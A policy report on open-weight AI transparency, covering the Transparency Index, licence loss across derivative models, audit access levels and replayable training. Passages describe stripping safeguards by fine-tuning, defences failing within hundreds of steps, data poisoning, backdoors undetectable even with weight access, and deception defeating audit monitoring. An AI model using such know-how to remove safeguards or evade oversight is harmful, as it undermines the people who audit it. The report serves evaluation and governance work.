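Alibaba's Qwen 3 is a useful test. It dates from 2025, but Qwen models still made up 19% of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026, according to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, checked item by item what Alibaba had disclosed about Qwen 3. Their findings can be set against the two standards:

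| Part | What Alibaba disclosed | OSI definition | Model Openness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Downloadable (most Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 licence) | Meets it | Meets Class III |
| Training code | Not released | Fails | Rules out Class II |
| Training data | Total size, but not the mix of languages or subjects, and no outside access | Fails | Rules out Class I, and is hardly a data card |
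| Test results | Published, but without the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests | Not required | Meets Class III, but rules out Class II |

Qwen 3 therefore fails OSI's definition on both code and data, even though people can download it under a licence that OSI approves for software. It also seems to fall short of even the framework's lowest class, because people can learn almost nothing about a dataset's contents from its total size.

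IBM's Granite 3.3 comes much closer to meeting the two standards. IBM was the only one of the 13 companies Wan and colleagues examined to release code for both training and running its model, and it described its data well enough for others to replicate it. This doesn't prove that Granite meets the standards, because the researchers scored disclosure and did not check each component's licence against them.

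### How the Transparency Index works

The two standards apply to individual releases. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose about their main model and their practices. It has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question worth one point. In the 2025 edition, they fall into three groups:

- 34 "upstream" indicators, on the data, computing power, code, energy and money that went into the model
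- 30 "model" indicators, on its design, abilities, risks, safeguards and release
- 36 "downstream" indicators, on who uses it, how the company monitors it, and the rules for using it

The researchers ask each company for a report that answers all 100 questions. If an important company declines, they compile a report from public sources. Two researchers then score every answer separately and discuss any differences. In 2025 they agreed 89% of the time before discussion. Finally, the company can contest its scores or supply more information.

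This last step raised the average score by almost ten points in 2025, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into the process. The seven companies that wrote their own reports that year scored considerably higher than the rest.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

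The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), used only information that was already public. In 2024 the researchers asked companies for reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of the rise in scores that year therefore came from companies answering questions that nobody had asked them in this form before.

The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers made many questions stricter, kept only nine of the 100 unchanged and scored a different set of companies, so the fall does not measure a change in companies' behaviour. Two other changes are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation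 Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Companies disclosed least about training data. On the five questions about its size, make-up and availability, the average score was 15%, and eight companies scored zero. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. If the training data included the test questions, a high score may reflect memory more than ability, and outsiders without the data will struggle to tell the difference.

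Disclosure of the missing information may also be shifting from public to private. Partnership on AI warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern private disclosure, while public reporting on the effects of models has progressed unevenly.

### Open-weight developers compared with closed ones

The five open-weight developers in the 2025 edition scored about 50 on average, compared with about 35 for the eight closed ones. Without IBM, the open-weight average falls to about 39. AI21 Labs scored 66, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Meta came first in 2023 but had fallen into the bottom half by 2025.

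The detailed scores are more informative than the averages. Here are three of the most influential open-weight developers next to three leading closed ones, with their points added together:

| Topic | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information about the model, such as its size and design | 9 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Risks and safeguards | 3 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

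The open-weight developers disclosed far more than the closed ones about the model itself, but far less about its dangers. Part of the difference in disclosure about the model comes from the release, since anyone who downloads a model can see its size and structure. Developers can publish weights and still disclose a great deal about risks, as IBM and AI21 Labs did. Two of the closed developers, Midjourney and xAI, scored zero on risks and safeguards.

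Outsiders could test DeepSeek's model only after its release, which weakens the argument that open weights make up for a developer's silence.

### What a disclosure score cannot show about safety

A company earns a point for publishing the results of its risk tests, whether they are good or bad. A developer that publishes a thorough report showing that its model gives useful help with biological weapons would therefore score higher than one that says nothing about a small, harmless translation model.

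The index also gives every question the same weight, so reporting the water used in training counts as much as reporting how the model performed in risk tests. For some questions, a company can earn the point by saying it lacks the information and naming who has it. This is reasonable in an index of transparency, but very different companies could each score 60.

The index also doesn't establish that the disclosures are true. The researchers check whether each answer is specific enough to meet the criteria, but they would need access to the company's data and systems to confirm most of what it discloses.

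Some of a developer's disclosures are also less informative when the model is open-weight. Usage figures leave out copies that people run privately, and safeguard tests do not apply to copies without the safeguards.

The scores still help identify gaps. Only four companies, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, both tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Readers have little information for judging whether the other nine released something dangerous.

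### Model cards, use policies and licences

Most people who download a model never see a transparency report. They see the page it comes from, which normally includes a model card. Chae and colleagues examined these pages for the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026:

| What they looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
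| A named licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety information | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable-use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The figure for safety information probably overstates how much developers disclose. The researchers searched the cards for keywords from a list of risks compiled by NIST, and found terms related to information security in 288 cards and to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256. But a keyword can appear in a one-line disclaimer as well as in a detailed test report. They found that many safety sections contain only a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed.

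The count of use policies may instead be too low. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the researchers left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including it would raise the share from 21% to about 40%. Leaving it out still seems right, since people can hardly follow a policy they have no reason to know about.

A model's download count explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety documentation it had, so user demand evidently does little to improve documentation. The developer mattered much more, and Meta and Google covered safety topics more fully than Qwen did.

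Chae and colleagues conclude that developers need three separate layers:

- Information. A safety card would say which other models influenced this one, how the developer trained it to behave safely, and how it performed under realistic misuse.
- Norms. A standard use policy would say what people may not do with the model.
- Law. A licence written for AI models would make the policy binding.

These layers often conflict. About 61% of the 500 models have permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad rights to use and share the material, sets out all the conditions for passing it on, and doesn't require users to accept anything. A developer who publishes a use policy alongside it is trying to restrict rights the licence has already granted.

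Chae and colleagues propose fixing this by rewriting Apache 2.0 for models and attaching a use policy to it. A model released under that licence would not be open by either standard above, since OSI requires freedom to use a system for any purpose and the Model Openness Framework excludes licences with use restrictions. Developers therefore have to choose between the open-source label and a use policy with some legal force.

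The legal force of these licences would be uncertain. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that they rely on copyright, and that it is unclear whether copyright covers weights. It also cites an argument that developers cannot sue people who receive a model second-hand, and that those who pass it on have no duty to enforce the restrictions.

Chae and colleagues accept that enforcement is hard and that developers have an incentive to describe their own models favourably. They hope selective disclosure would be more difficult if developers had to keep three layers consistent. This is plausible, but they say it is an open question whether any of it would reduce misuse.

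### Weights do not record how a developer made them

A model's weights are the result of training and don't record how it was done, though the term "open" suggests that people can look inside the model and see how it came about.

If a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, a tester can confirm this by asking. But the weights come with no record of whether the developer removed chemistry texts from the training data, trained the model to refuse afterwards, or trained it on answers from another company's model that already refused. The explanation could matter a great deal for predicting how the model will behave after further training, because a model that never learned the chemistry may be harder to misuse than one that learned both the chemistry and the refusal.

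Chae and colleagues describe a "hidden heritage" problem. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, or use other models to grade the answers, but rarely disclose this in any standard form. People who build on the resulting model cannot tell where its behavior came from or whether it has inherited another model's faults.

The Open Source Initiative similarly argues that without the training code and intermediate versions of a model, auditors cannot tell when a bias entered it, which makes the bias very difficult to correct at the source.

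*Project Greenhouse*, an October 2026 paper on building fully open search systems, notes that an organisation with only the weights can keep training a model but cannot rebuild it with a different data mixture, training objective or architecture. The paper warns that an organisation that depends on new versions from the original developer may reach a "dead end" if the developer stops publishing them.

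Publishing weights therefore cannot replace publishing documentation. Even when a developer publishes both, a copy of the model automatically includes the weights but includes the documentation only if someone decides to add it.

### What happens to use restrictions when people adapt a model

Some licences try to make people pass the documents on. One is the licence for StarCoder, a code-writing model from the BigCode research project. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), anyone who shares the model or a modified version has to include the same or similar use restrictions and a model card at least as good as the original.

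Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, tested how well restrictions survive in practice. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about 1.03 million links in which one model derives from another. The links cover several kinds of adaptation:

- fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples
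- merging, which combines the weights of two or more models
- quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to make the model smaller
- distillation, pruning and small add-ons called adapters

They then found 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, and traced 133,812 descendants of these models, up to ten steps away. A fine-tuned version of an original is one step away, and a compressed copy of that version is two.

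The first measure was the share of descendants that still showed any use restriction in their public licence information. It halved every 1.31 steps, so a share that started at 100% would fall to about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all lost restrictions in roughly this way.

Losing the visible restriction does not always mean that somebody broke the rules. To see how often an outsider could tell, Xu and colleagues sorted the descendants into four groups:

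- Decidable. The public evidence is enough to determine which restrictions apply.
- Inconsistent. The model has a permissive licence although an earlier model's licence required restrictions to carry over.
- Missing. The model has no recognisable licence information.
- Ambiguous. The model has a licence, but an earlier model in the chain doesn't, or a merged model's parents have conflicting terms.

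Suppose Ana fine-tunes a restricted model and leaves the licence field blank. Her model belongs in the "missing" group. Ben then compresses Ana's model and labels it MIT-licensed. His model is "ambiguous", because nobody can tell from the public record whether Ana's version was still restricted. If Ana had kept a licence that required restrictions to carry over, Ben's MIT label would have been "inconsistent", and a reviewer could have spotted the mistake.

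The auditable share at *h* steps is everything outside the missing and ambiguous groups:

D(*h*) = 1 − (missing + ambiguous)

The "governance horizon" is the first step at which D(*h*) falls to 20% or less. In this data it is seven steps, where the auditable share is 9%. At that distance, an outsider usually cannot tell from public information which restrictions apply.

A horizon of seven steps makes the situation sound better than it is, because most of the loss of auditability happens the first time somebody adapts a model. Only 38% of models were auditable after one step. The share rose above half at some points between two and four steps, then fell to 26% at six. The horizon also depends on the 20% threshold. It would still be seven steps at 10%, but six at 30% and one at 40%.

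Licence restrictions seem slightly more likely to be dropped when restricted and unrestricted models are merged. Developers gave permissive licences to 6.6% of merged models with both kinds of parent, compared with 4.5% of those whose parents were all restricted. The age of the models may explain part of the difference.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, the main public library of Python software. They followed packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derived software to keep the same terms. The average strictness of licences fell from 1.00 to 0.42 over two steps, then mostly levelled off instead of approaching zero. They attribute the difference to software packages listing what they depend on in a form that computers can read. This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison isn't exact because one measure tracks how strict a licence is and the other tracks whether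 a restriction is visible at all.

The study has other limits. It covers one platform at one moment, and legal duties can persist even when nobody has written them down. It also relies on links that Xu and colleagues could find in public records. It misses adapted models uploaded without any hint of their origin, so the true loss of information may be greater.

### Licences that get lost without bad intentions

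Much of this loss probably comes from carelessness or confusion. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* reports a February 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues, which found that 95.8% of Hugging Face models labelled with a permissive licence omitted the licence text those licences require. A model's licence notice reached the finished application in fewer than 6% of cases. A model page can name a licence, as 85% did in the sample of Chae and colleagues, without complying with it.

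People who try to follow the rules can also run into contradictions. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined speech models for Central Kurdish that researchers had built on F5-TTS. The F5-TTS code has the permissive MIT licence, but the trained weights are for non-commercial use only, so anyone who adapts the weights inherits that restriction. It is also unclear whether converting such a model to a smaller format creates a "derivative" under a Creative Commons licence, because no court has decided the question. The model card encourages people to use the models, but users have to work out for themselves whether their use is allowed.

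### What hosting platforms can and cannot enforce

The original developer rarely knows who has adapted its model. Hugging Face and similar sites are better placed to act because many adapted models are hosted on them.

Model marketplaces sometimes enforce upstream licence terms. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a model fine-tuned to sing in the voice of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Staff judged that people were using it for political purposes, and cited the licence of an earlier project it depended on, which prohibited such use. A marketplace can therefore enforce a restriction against a later model if the model's origin is known and someone complains.

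The case also shows the risks of leaving enforcement to a company. The decision involved political speech, and Hugging Face at first redacted its record of the request. It restored part of the record after journalists reported on the research, and said the rightsholder had made the request.

A platform's powers depend mainly on whether people use its site and tell it the truth:

| What a platform can do | Where that power ends |
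|---|---|
| Remove a model or hide it from search | It cannot delete copies that people have downloaded, or keep them off other sites. |
| Require a licence and a list of parent models with every upload | It cannot easily tell whether the uploader left something out. |
| Make people accept a use policy before downloading | It cannot see what they do afterwards, or who gets the files from them. |
| Copy a parent's restrictions to new versions automatically | It has nothing to copy if no parent has a clear licence. |

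The last of these limits turns out to be important. Xu and colleagues simulated what would happen if a platform filled in missing licences, using different rules and levels of enforcement. Under one rule, a model without a licence takes on the strictest terms among its ancestors. Under the other, every such model must have a declared licence, and those with no ancestor to copy from count as restricted by default. These are the average horizons, in steps:

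| Share of missing licences the platform deals with | Strictest ancestor | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Copying licences from ancestor models achieves almost nothing until the platform covers nearly every model, because many chains have no usable licence anywhere. Mandatory declaration does better, partly because the simulation treats a model's status as decidable once it has a default label, even if that label doesn't match what the original developer wanted. Default labels would restrict some models on paper that nobody meant to restrict, so a platform would need a way for their makers to correct the record.

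At 75%, the results also vary widely depending on which models the platform reaches. Achieving that level across more than two million models would take a lot of work, but a platform could start with the most-downloaded originals and their direct descendants. The first few steps of descent contain the most models, and mandatory declaration would help there even if longer chains stayed unclear.

Chae and colleagues also suggest milder measures, such as showing safety information before a download, giving badges to well-documented models, and letting users report violations. These would take little effort, but they influence only people who use the platform and care about their standing on it.

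Xu and colleagues propose attaching the record to the model itself, through cryptographically signed licence histories, provenance marks in the weights, or a registry of which model came from which. None of these methods is ready for use across a whole platform. A signed history would let an honest developer prove where a model came from, but someone who wants to hide its origin could upload the weights without that history.

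## What outside auditors can check

Outside auditors are limited mainly by what they can see. When a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders can examine the finished model unusually well, but they learn little from the weights about how the company trained the model or decided to release it.

### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing, and added "outside-the-box" for information about how a company developed and deployed a system. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of leading closed models could mostly just send them inputs and read the outputs. Each kind of access suits different claims:

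| Access | What the auditor can do | A claim the auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Send inputs and read outputs | The service refuses to help with fraud |
| Some internal information (grey-box) | Also see, for example, how likely the model was to give other answers | Its refusals are not borderline |
| Weights and internal states (white-box) | Search for failures more efficiently, study the model's inner workings, train it further | The model lacks a dangerous skill and isn't just declining to use it |
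| Development records (outside-the-box) | Read the training data, code, documents and internal test results | The developer removed medical records from the data |

Later proposals add interviews with staff, which can test claims such as whether the safety team could have stopped a release.

An open-weight release gives everybody white-box access, but outside-the-box access only to whatever the developer chooses to publish.

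Audits that rely only on querying a model have several weaknesses. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they often miss rare failures. A developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying problem. Auditors also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. This matters especially if the developer later publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model without the filter.

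*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least queries. Queries produce evidence about the system as people will use it, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk of leaks than deeper access. The paper agrees with Casper, Kolt and their co-authors that some audits need more than queries, but they disagree about how often.

Researchers' access to a model seems to limit what they study. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that most studies that fine-tuned models or examined their internals needed the weights. Researchers who used closed models did almost nothing except prompt them.

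### A proposal for auditing whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for deeper audits. It proposes that independent experts use non-public information to verify what leading developers say about safety and security, and to compare the developers' practices with relevant standards.

They would audit the company and not just its best-known model. A flagship product may be well controlled while staff use a less guarded model internally, or a model that behaves safely in a chat window may cause harm once somebody connects it to other tools. Auditors would therefore look at models and the software around them, computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. They would cover four kinds of risk:

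- deliberate misuse
- unintended behaviour by the system
- theft of, or tampering with, models and data
- harms that develop through people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence

Because audits differ in depth, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain:

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
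|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, with filters on and off, and some internal documents | Anything the company conceals; abilities that take sophisticated testing to find |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; undisclosed training runs |
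| 3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, short-notice visits | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, only level 1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 possibly during 2027 with enough investment. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art.

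An audit's result means little unless the reader knows the audit's level. An auditor at level 1 might conclude that three weeks of queries produced no evidence of a dangerous skill. An auditor at level 2 could say that the company ran the tests it described and followed its own rules for this release. Neither auditor could rule out that the company had a hidden model.

The proposal also sets conditions for independence:

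- An auditor's pay should not depend on the result. At level 3, the money should not come from the audited company at all.
- Lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and other members of the team should disclose theirs.
- Audit firms should not rely on one client for much of their income, and should keep audits separate from consulting.
- People who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, should wait for a period first.
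- Contracts should have standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.
- An oversight body should inspect the auditors' work and be able to withdraw their credentials.

These rules are meant to prevent the kinds of failures seen in other industries. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, whose auditors earned most of their revenue from a few large clients, and the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work. But the strictest rules apply to audit levels that nobody could yet perform, while at level 1 auditors mainly have to disclose conflicts of interest. Because the field is small and many of its experts own shares in AI companies, the proposal would let recent employees work on narrow parts of an audit.

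Some contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and UL Solutions. Their interest is a reason to want independent evidence that audits at the more expensive levels find more problems, but it doesn't undermine the analysis of access.

### What published weights supply

Brundage and colleagues wrote mainly about closed models, and say that only some of their proposal applies to open-weight ones. Comparing their requirements with a typical open-weight release shows roughly which parts:

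| Subject of the audit | What outsiders can do with the weights | What still needs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities and weaknesses | Run, probe and retrain the released model | Unreleased models, including ones that staff use internally |
| Safeguards | Test those that the developer trained into the model | Filters and monitoring on the company's own service |
| Identity of the model | Confirm that two copies of the file are the same | Whether the company's own service runs that file |
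| Training | Very little | Data, logs and records of computing power |
| Decisions about release | Nothing | Risk assessments, meeting records, incident reports and interviews |

An audit based only on published weights doesn't fit any of the four levels. The auditor has the full model access that the proposal reserves for level 3, but may lack even the organisation chart and written statements that come with level 1. Such an audit can support strong conclusions about the released model but hardly any about the company.

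Published weights solve one problem of independence, because auditors don't need the developer's permission to test the model and the developer cannot cut them off for publishing bad results. But no one has to pay for the work, and few volunteers could afford even the $300,000 estimated for the cheapest level.

### Why open-weight models need their own evaluations

Evaluators of a closed model can reasonably test the system customers will use, with its filters and monitoring. With an open-weight model, they have to consider the versions other people might make from it. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing practice, mostly designed for closed models, misses the risks these versions pose. They propose "proportional evaluation", which accounts for the distinct risks of open weights. They also reviewed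 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family fulfilled the four approaches they label PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that, to their knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release tests of what the model could do after deliberate harmful fine-tuning.

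In outline, a test for worst-case misuse works like this:

1. Before release, the evaluators remove the model's safeguards.
2. They give it the further training and tools that a capable misuser could plausibly obtain.
3. They measure how well it performs on dangerous tasks, using questions they keep confidential.
4. They compare the result with what people can already do using other models, and with any fixed limit the developer has set.

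Testing a modified model can justify withholding the original but can't prove that the original is safe. If the modified model performs a dangerous task, a dangerous version exists. If it fails, the evaluators have learned only that their methods and budget weren't enough to produce one. They should therefore report how much effort they made, although researchers don't yet agree whether to measure it in computing power, training steps, data or working time.

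Light testing can make safeguards look much stronger than they are. Researchers who develop resistant models often report that the models withstand thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams have tested the same kinds of defence, the best have held for only several hundred training steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Safeguards that survive fine-tuning may also fail when someone compresses the model or merges it with another, and testing every combination of these changes would be far too expensive.

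Removing dangerous material from the training data seems more promising. Filtering out whole scientific fields has greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and one method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. But that method also discarded many harmless documents, and another attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. A model that has never learned about biological threats can still answer questions about them when someone supplies a relevant textbook or paper. Evaluators therefore need to test models both with and without search tools and documents.

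This work has to happen before release to affect whether the model is released, so it normally needs the developer's cooperation. Outsiders can repeat it after release, which at least gives developers a reason not to exaggerate their safeguards.

### OPEN-1B and training that outsiders can replay

None of these tests show how a developer trained a model. An auditor can't reliably check this by repeating the training with the published code and data, because in practice the weights will come out slightly different even if everybody is honest.

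An auditor who repeats a training run can get different weights because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the answer to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, then adds 100, it rounds the answer to 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and training involves an enormous number of sums. When the weights differ, the auditor cannot tell whether the cause was rounding or something the developer hid.

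In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity for a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that performs every sum in a fixed order and gives exactly the same answer on different kinds of chip. Gensyn also fixed the order of the training text and the random numbers, so neither depends on how many machines take part.

#### What Gensyn recorded

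The training took 80,957 steps, in each of which the model processed a batch of text and adjusted its weights. It covered 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and ran for about 28 days on 48 Nvidia H100 chips. Gensyn published:

- the pretraining data and the code
- the model's state every 100 steps, known as a checkpoint
- a hash for every step, which is a short code computed from the text, weights and other values involved, and which changes if any of them change
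- a program with which anyone can replay a step

#### How auditors divide the work

To check a training step, an auditor starts with the model's state just before the step and reconstructs the batch of text used in it. The auditor's computer then does the work of all 48 chips one after another, combines the results in the original order, updates the weights and computes the hash. If the hash matches the published one, the step followed the declared recipe.

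A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 H100 chips, so one H100 would take about 22 minutes at the same speed per chip, and a home computer longer. Gensyn published checkpoints only every 100 steps, so checking a step halfway between two of them presumably means replaying the 50 steps before it, which would take one H100 almost 19 hours. Replaying the whole run would take it more than three and a half years.

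Gensyn proposes that many auditors each certify a few steps until together they have covered the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues don't report how many steps outsiders have certified, so the scheme shows that people could check the whole run, but not whether they have.

Auditors who check part of a run may miss tampering. If they check a random share *p* of the run, and a developer altered *k* separate steps, the chance of finding at least one alteration is about 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. If the developer altered ten steps, checking 1% of the run gives a 10% chance of finding one, and checking half gives a 99.9% chance. If the developer altered a single step, checking half gives only a 50% chance. Somebody could tamper with a model using only a few documents, so the strong guarantee requires auditors to cover nearly every step.

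#### What a mismatch proves

If the auditor's own computer and software worked correctly, a mismatch proves that the published code and data do not produce the published result at that step. It doesn't prove fraud, because a faulty chip, a corrupted file or a bug could also cause a mismatch, so other auditors would need to repeat the step and investigate. Gensyn's staff made similar comparisons during their run, which stopped and restarted several times, by checking the hashes of the steps they had to repeat.

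A complete set of matches would show that the developer added no undeclared data during pretraining, but not that the declared data was harmless. Donaghy and colleagues say an auditor can be certain which biases the model may have. This seems too strong, since knowing which documents went in isn't the same as knowing what the model learned from 400 billion tokens. The check also relies on a library that Gensyn calls proprietary, so a suspicious auditor would want an independent version.

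#### The cost, and whether it could reach frontier scale

Donaghy and colleagues put the slowdown at about five times compared with ordinary optimised software, excluding hashing. With a hash at every step, as in the actual run, the system processed 169,000 tokens a second, almost seven times slower than the ordinary version's 1.14 million. Gensyn expects to remove most of the slowdown from hashing by computing the hashes on the chips themselves.

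The model was also somewhat worse at predicting text than a comparison version trained with standard software. Gensyn had used less precise arithmetic to save time. The model averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. Much of that difference could be because OLMo 2 1B was trained on ten times as much data, though Gensyn used less data partly because its method was slow.

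Several obstacles stand between OPEN-1B and a frontier model:

- Size. At the precision Gensyn used, the weights and the running averages needed to update them take up about 16 gigabytes. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B they would take about 4,000, far beyond the memory of an ordinary computer, so fewer people could act as auditors.
- Scale of the training. Gensyn tested its system on no more than 48 chips. Going from 8 to 48, it kept 71% of its efficiency, and the cost of combining results between machines rose quickly.
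- Money. A fivefold slowdown would turn a $100 million training run into a $500 million one.
- Later training. The audit covers pretraining, but developers usually teach a model to follow instructions and refuse requests afterwards.
- Data. Auditors can replay only what they have, and most developers will not publish their training data.

Better engineering could reduce the slowdown, and large institutions could do the audits instead of home users. The data problem is harder to solve because it comes from law and competition, not computing. For now, OPEN-1B is good evidence that the training of small models can be verified, but only weak evidence about the largest models.

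### What full transparency leaves unproved

Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues at ETH Zurich doubt that even fully open models deserve the trust people place in open-source software. Their review of existing research, *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), identifies several ways in which the comparison fails.

**The published pipeline may not be the one the developer ran.** People can rebuild a software program from its source code and check that it matches the one they downloaded, but Zingg and colleagues find no practical equivalent for frontier models. Some proposed proofs of training are too easy to defeat, while others cost the developer too much. They accept that verifiable training has worked for models with about a billion parameters, but consider it too inefficient for frontier models and too demanding for the people who would do the checking.

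**Few people can do the checking.** Nobody can read a model's weights the way they can read source code, which programmers write for other people to read. Frontier training sets are too large to inspect in enough depth, even with automated tools. Reviewers need considerable expertise just to build a detector for one kind of problem. Even if many people could in theory inspect a model, it doesn't follow that many will do it competently.

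**Inspection does not reliably reveal tampering.** Experiments have shown that a few altered documents in the training data can change how a model behaves, and that people can disguise these documents. Existing detectors catch some altered models but often miss others. A theoretical proof also shows that someone can plant hidden behaviour that no practical test would find, even with full access to the weights. And if an auditor finds altered documents, the developer may have collected them from the internet without knowing they had been altered.

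OPEN-1B addresses only the first of these difficulties, and only for a small model. A perfect replay would reproduce any tampering already in the declared data.

Zingg and colleagues mention another approach, in which a developer trains the model inside secure hardware that signs a record of the code, data and resulting weights. People would then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the developer. So far, this has worked only for small models and fine-tuning.

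These findings are a strong argument against the claim that full transparency removes the need to trust a developer, but a much weaker argument for secrecy. The group itself says that people with a fully open model can make every check that users of a closed model can, and many more. For example, they can search the data for benchmark questions and read the code that prepares the data and runs the model. That code can be reviewed in much the same way as other software, and researchers have already found malicious code in models on Hugging Face.

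Transparency also helps attackers, and Zingg and colleagues think the balance currently favours attackers because models are so hard to repair. But most of that help comes from the weights. The evidence suggests that releasing data and code adds a smaller risk, so a developer that has already decided to publish the weights need only weigh that added risk against the checks that the data and code make possible.

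### Private access to closed models

A closed developer can reply that outsiders can audit it properly without it publishing anything, because it can give selected auditors access to its weights, data, records and staff under a confidentiality agreement. The 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues describes an arrangement in which auditors can run any test on a model but cannot copy it. Brundage and colleagues suggest using secure rooms and monitored computers, and splitting sensitive information between members of the audit team, as companies already do when they consider a merger.

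This is a good reply as far as audit depth goes. Unlike people who have only the published weights, auditors with private access can examine a model before release, look at models the company never releases, and ask staff whether anyone raised objections.

Few developers have offered this much access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users or could only send queries. A few projects, mainly with government institutes, had gone further. Anthropic and AISI had tried a system that protects both the model and the auditors' tests, but only with small models not in commercial use. Contracts were usually confidential, and companies sometimes did not name the evaluators.

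Private audits also leave the public with less to verify. The table below compares a closed model that has had a thorough private audit with models whose developers have published material but admitted no auditors:

| Claim | Closed, with a private audit | Open-weight | Fully open, with replayable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model behaves as described | People can query the service, but must trust the auditor about its internals | Anyone with the hardware can test it | Anyone with the hardware can test it |
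| The data contained no private medical records | People must trust the auditor | People must trust the developer | Anyone can search the data, though a search may miss some |
| Training followed the stated process | People must trust the auditor | People must trust the developer | Anyone can check part of it |
| The company followed its own release rules | People must trust the auditor | People must trust the developer | People must trust the developer |

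A private audit can provide more assurance than weights alone about everything except the finished model, because an independent auditor is usually more trustworthy than the developer. The added assurance depends on who chose and paid the auditor, what the auditor could see, and whether the published report includes these details.

Developers of open-weight models could also let private auditors test their models before release. If the auditors published a hash of the file they tested, anyone who later downloaded the model could confirm that it was the same file, and repeat any test whose method the auditors had made public.

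## Recent releases and who examined them first

OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 is a precedent for both private tests before a release and public checks after it. At each stage, OpenAI could still withhold the next version but could not take back those already released. Later releases differ in who saw the model early, what those people were free to publish, and whether anyone could still act on what they found.

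### gpt-oss

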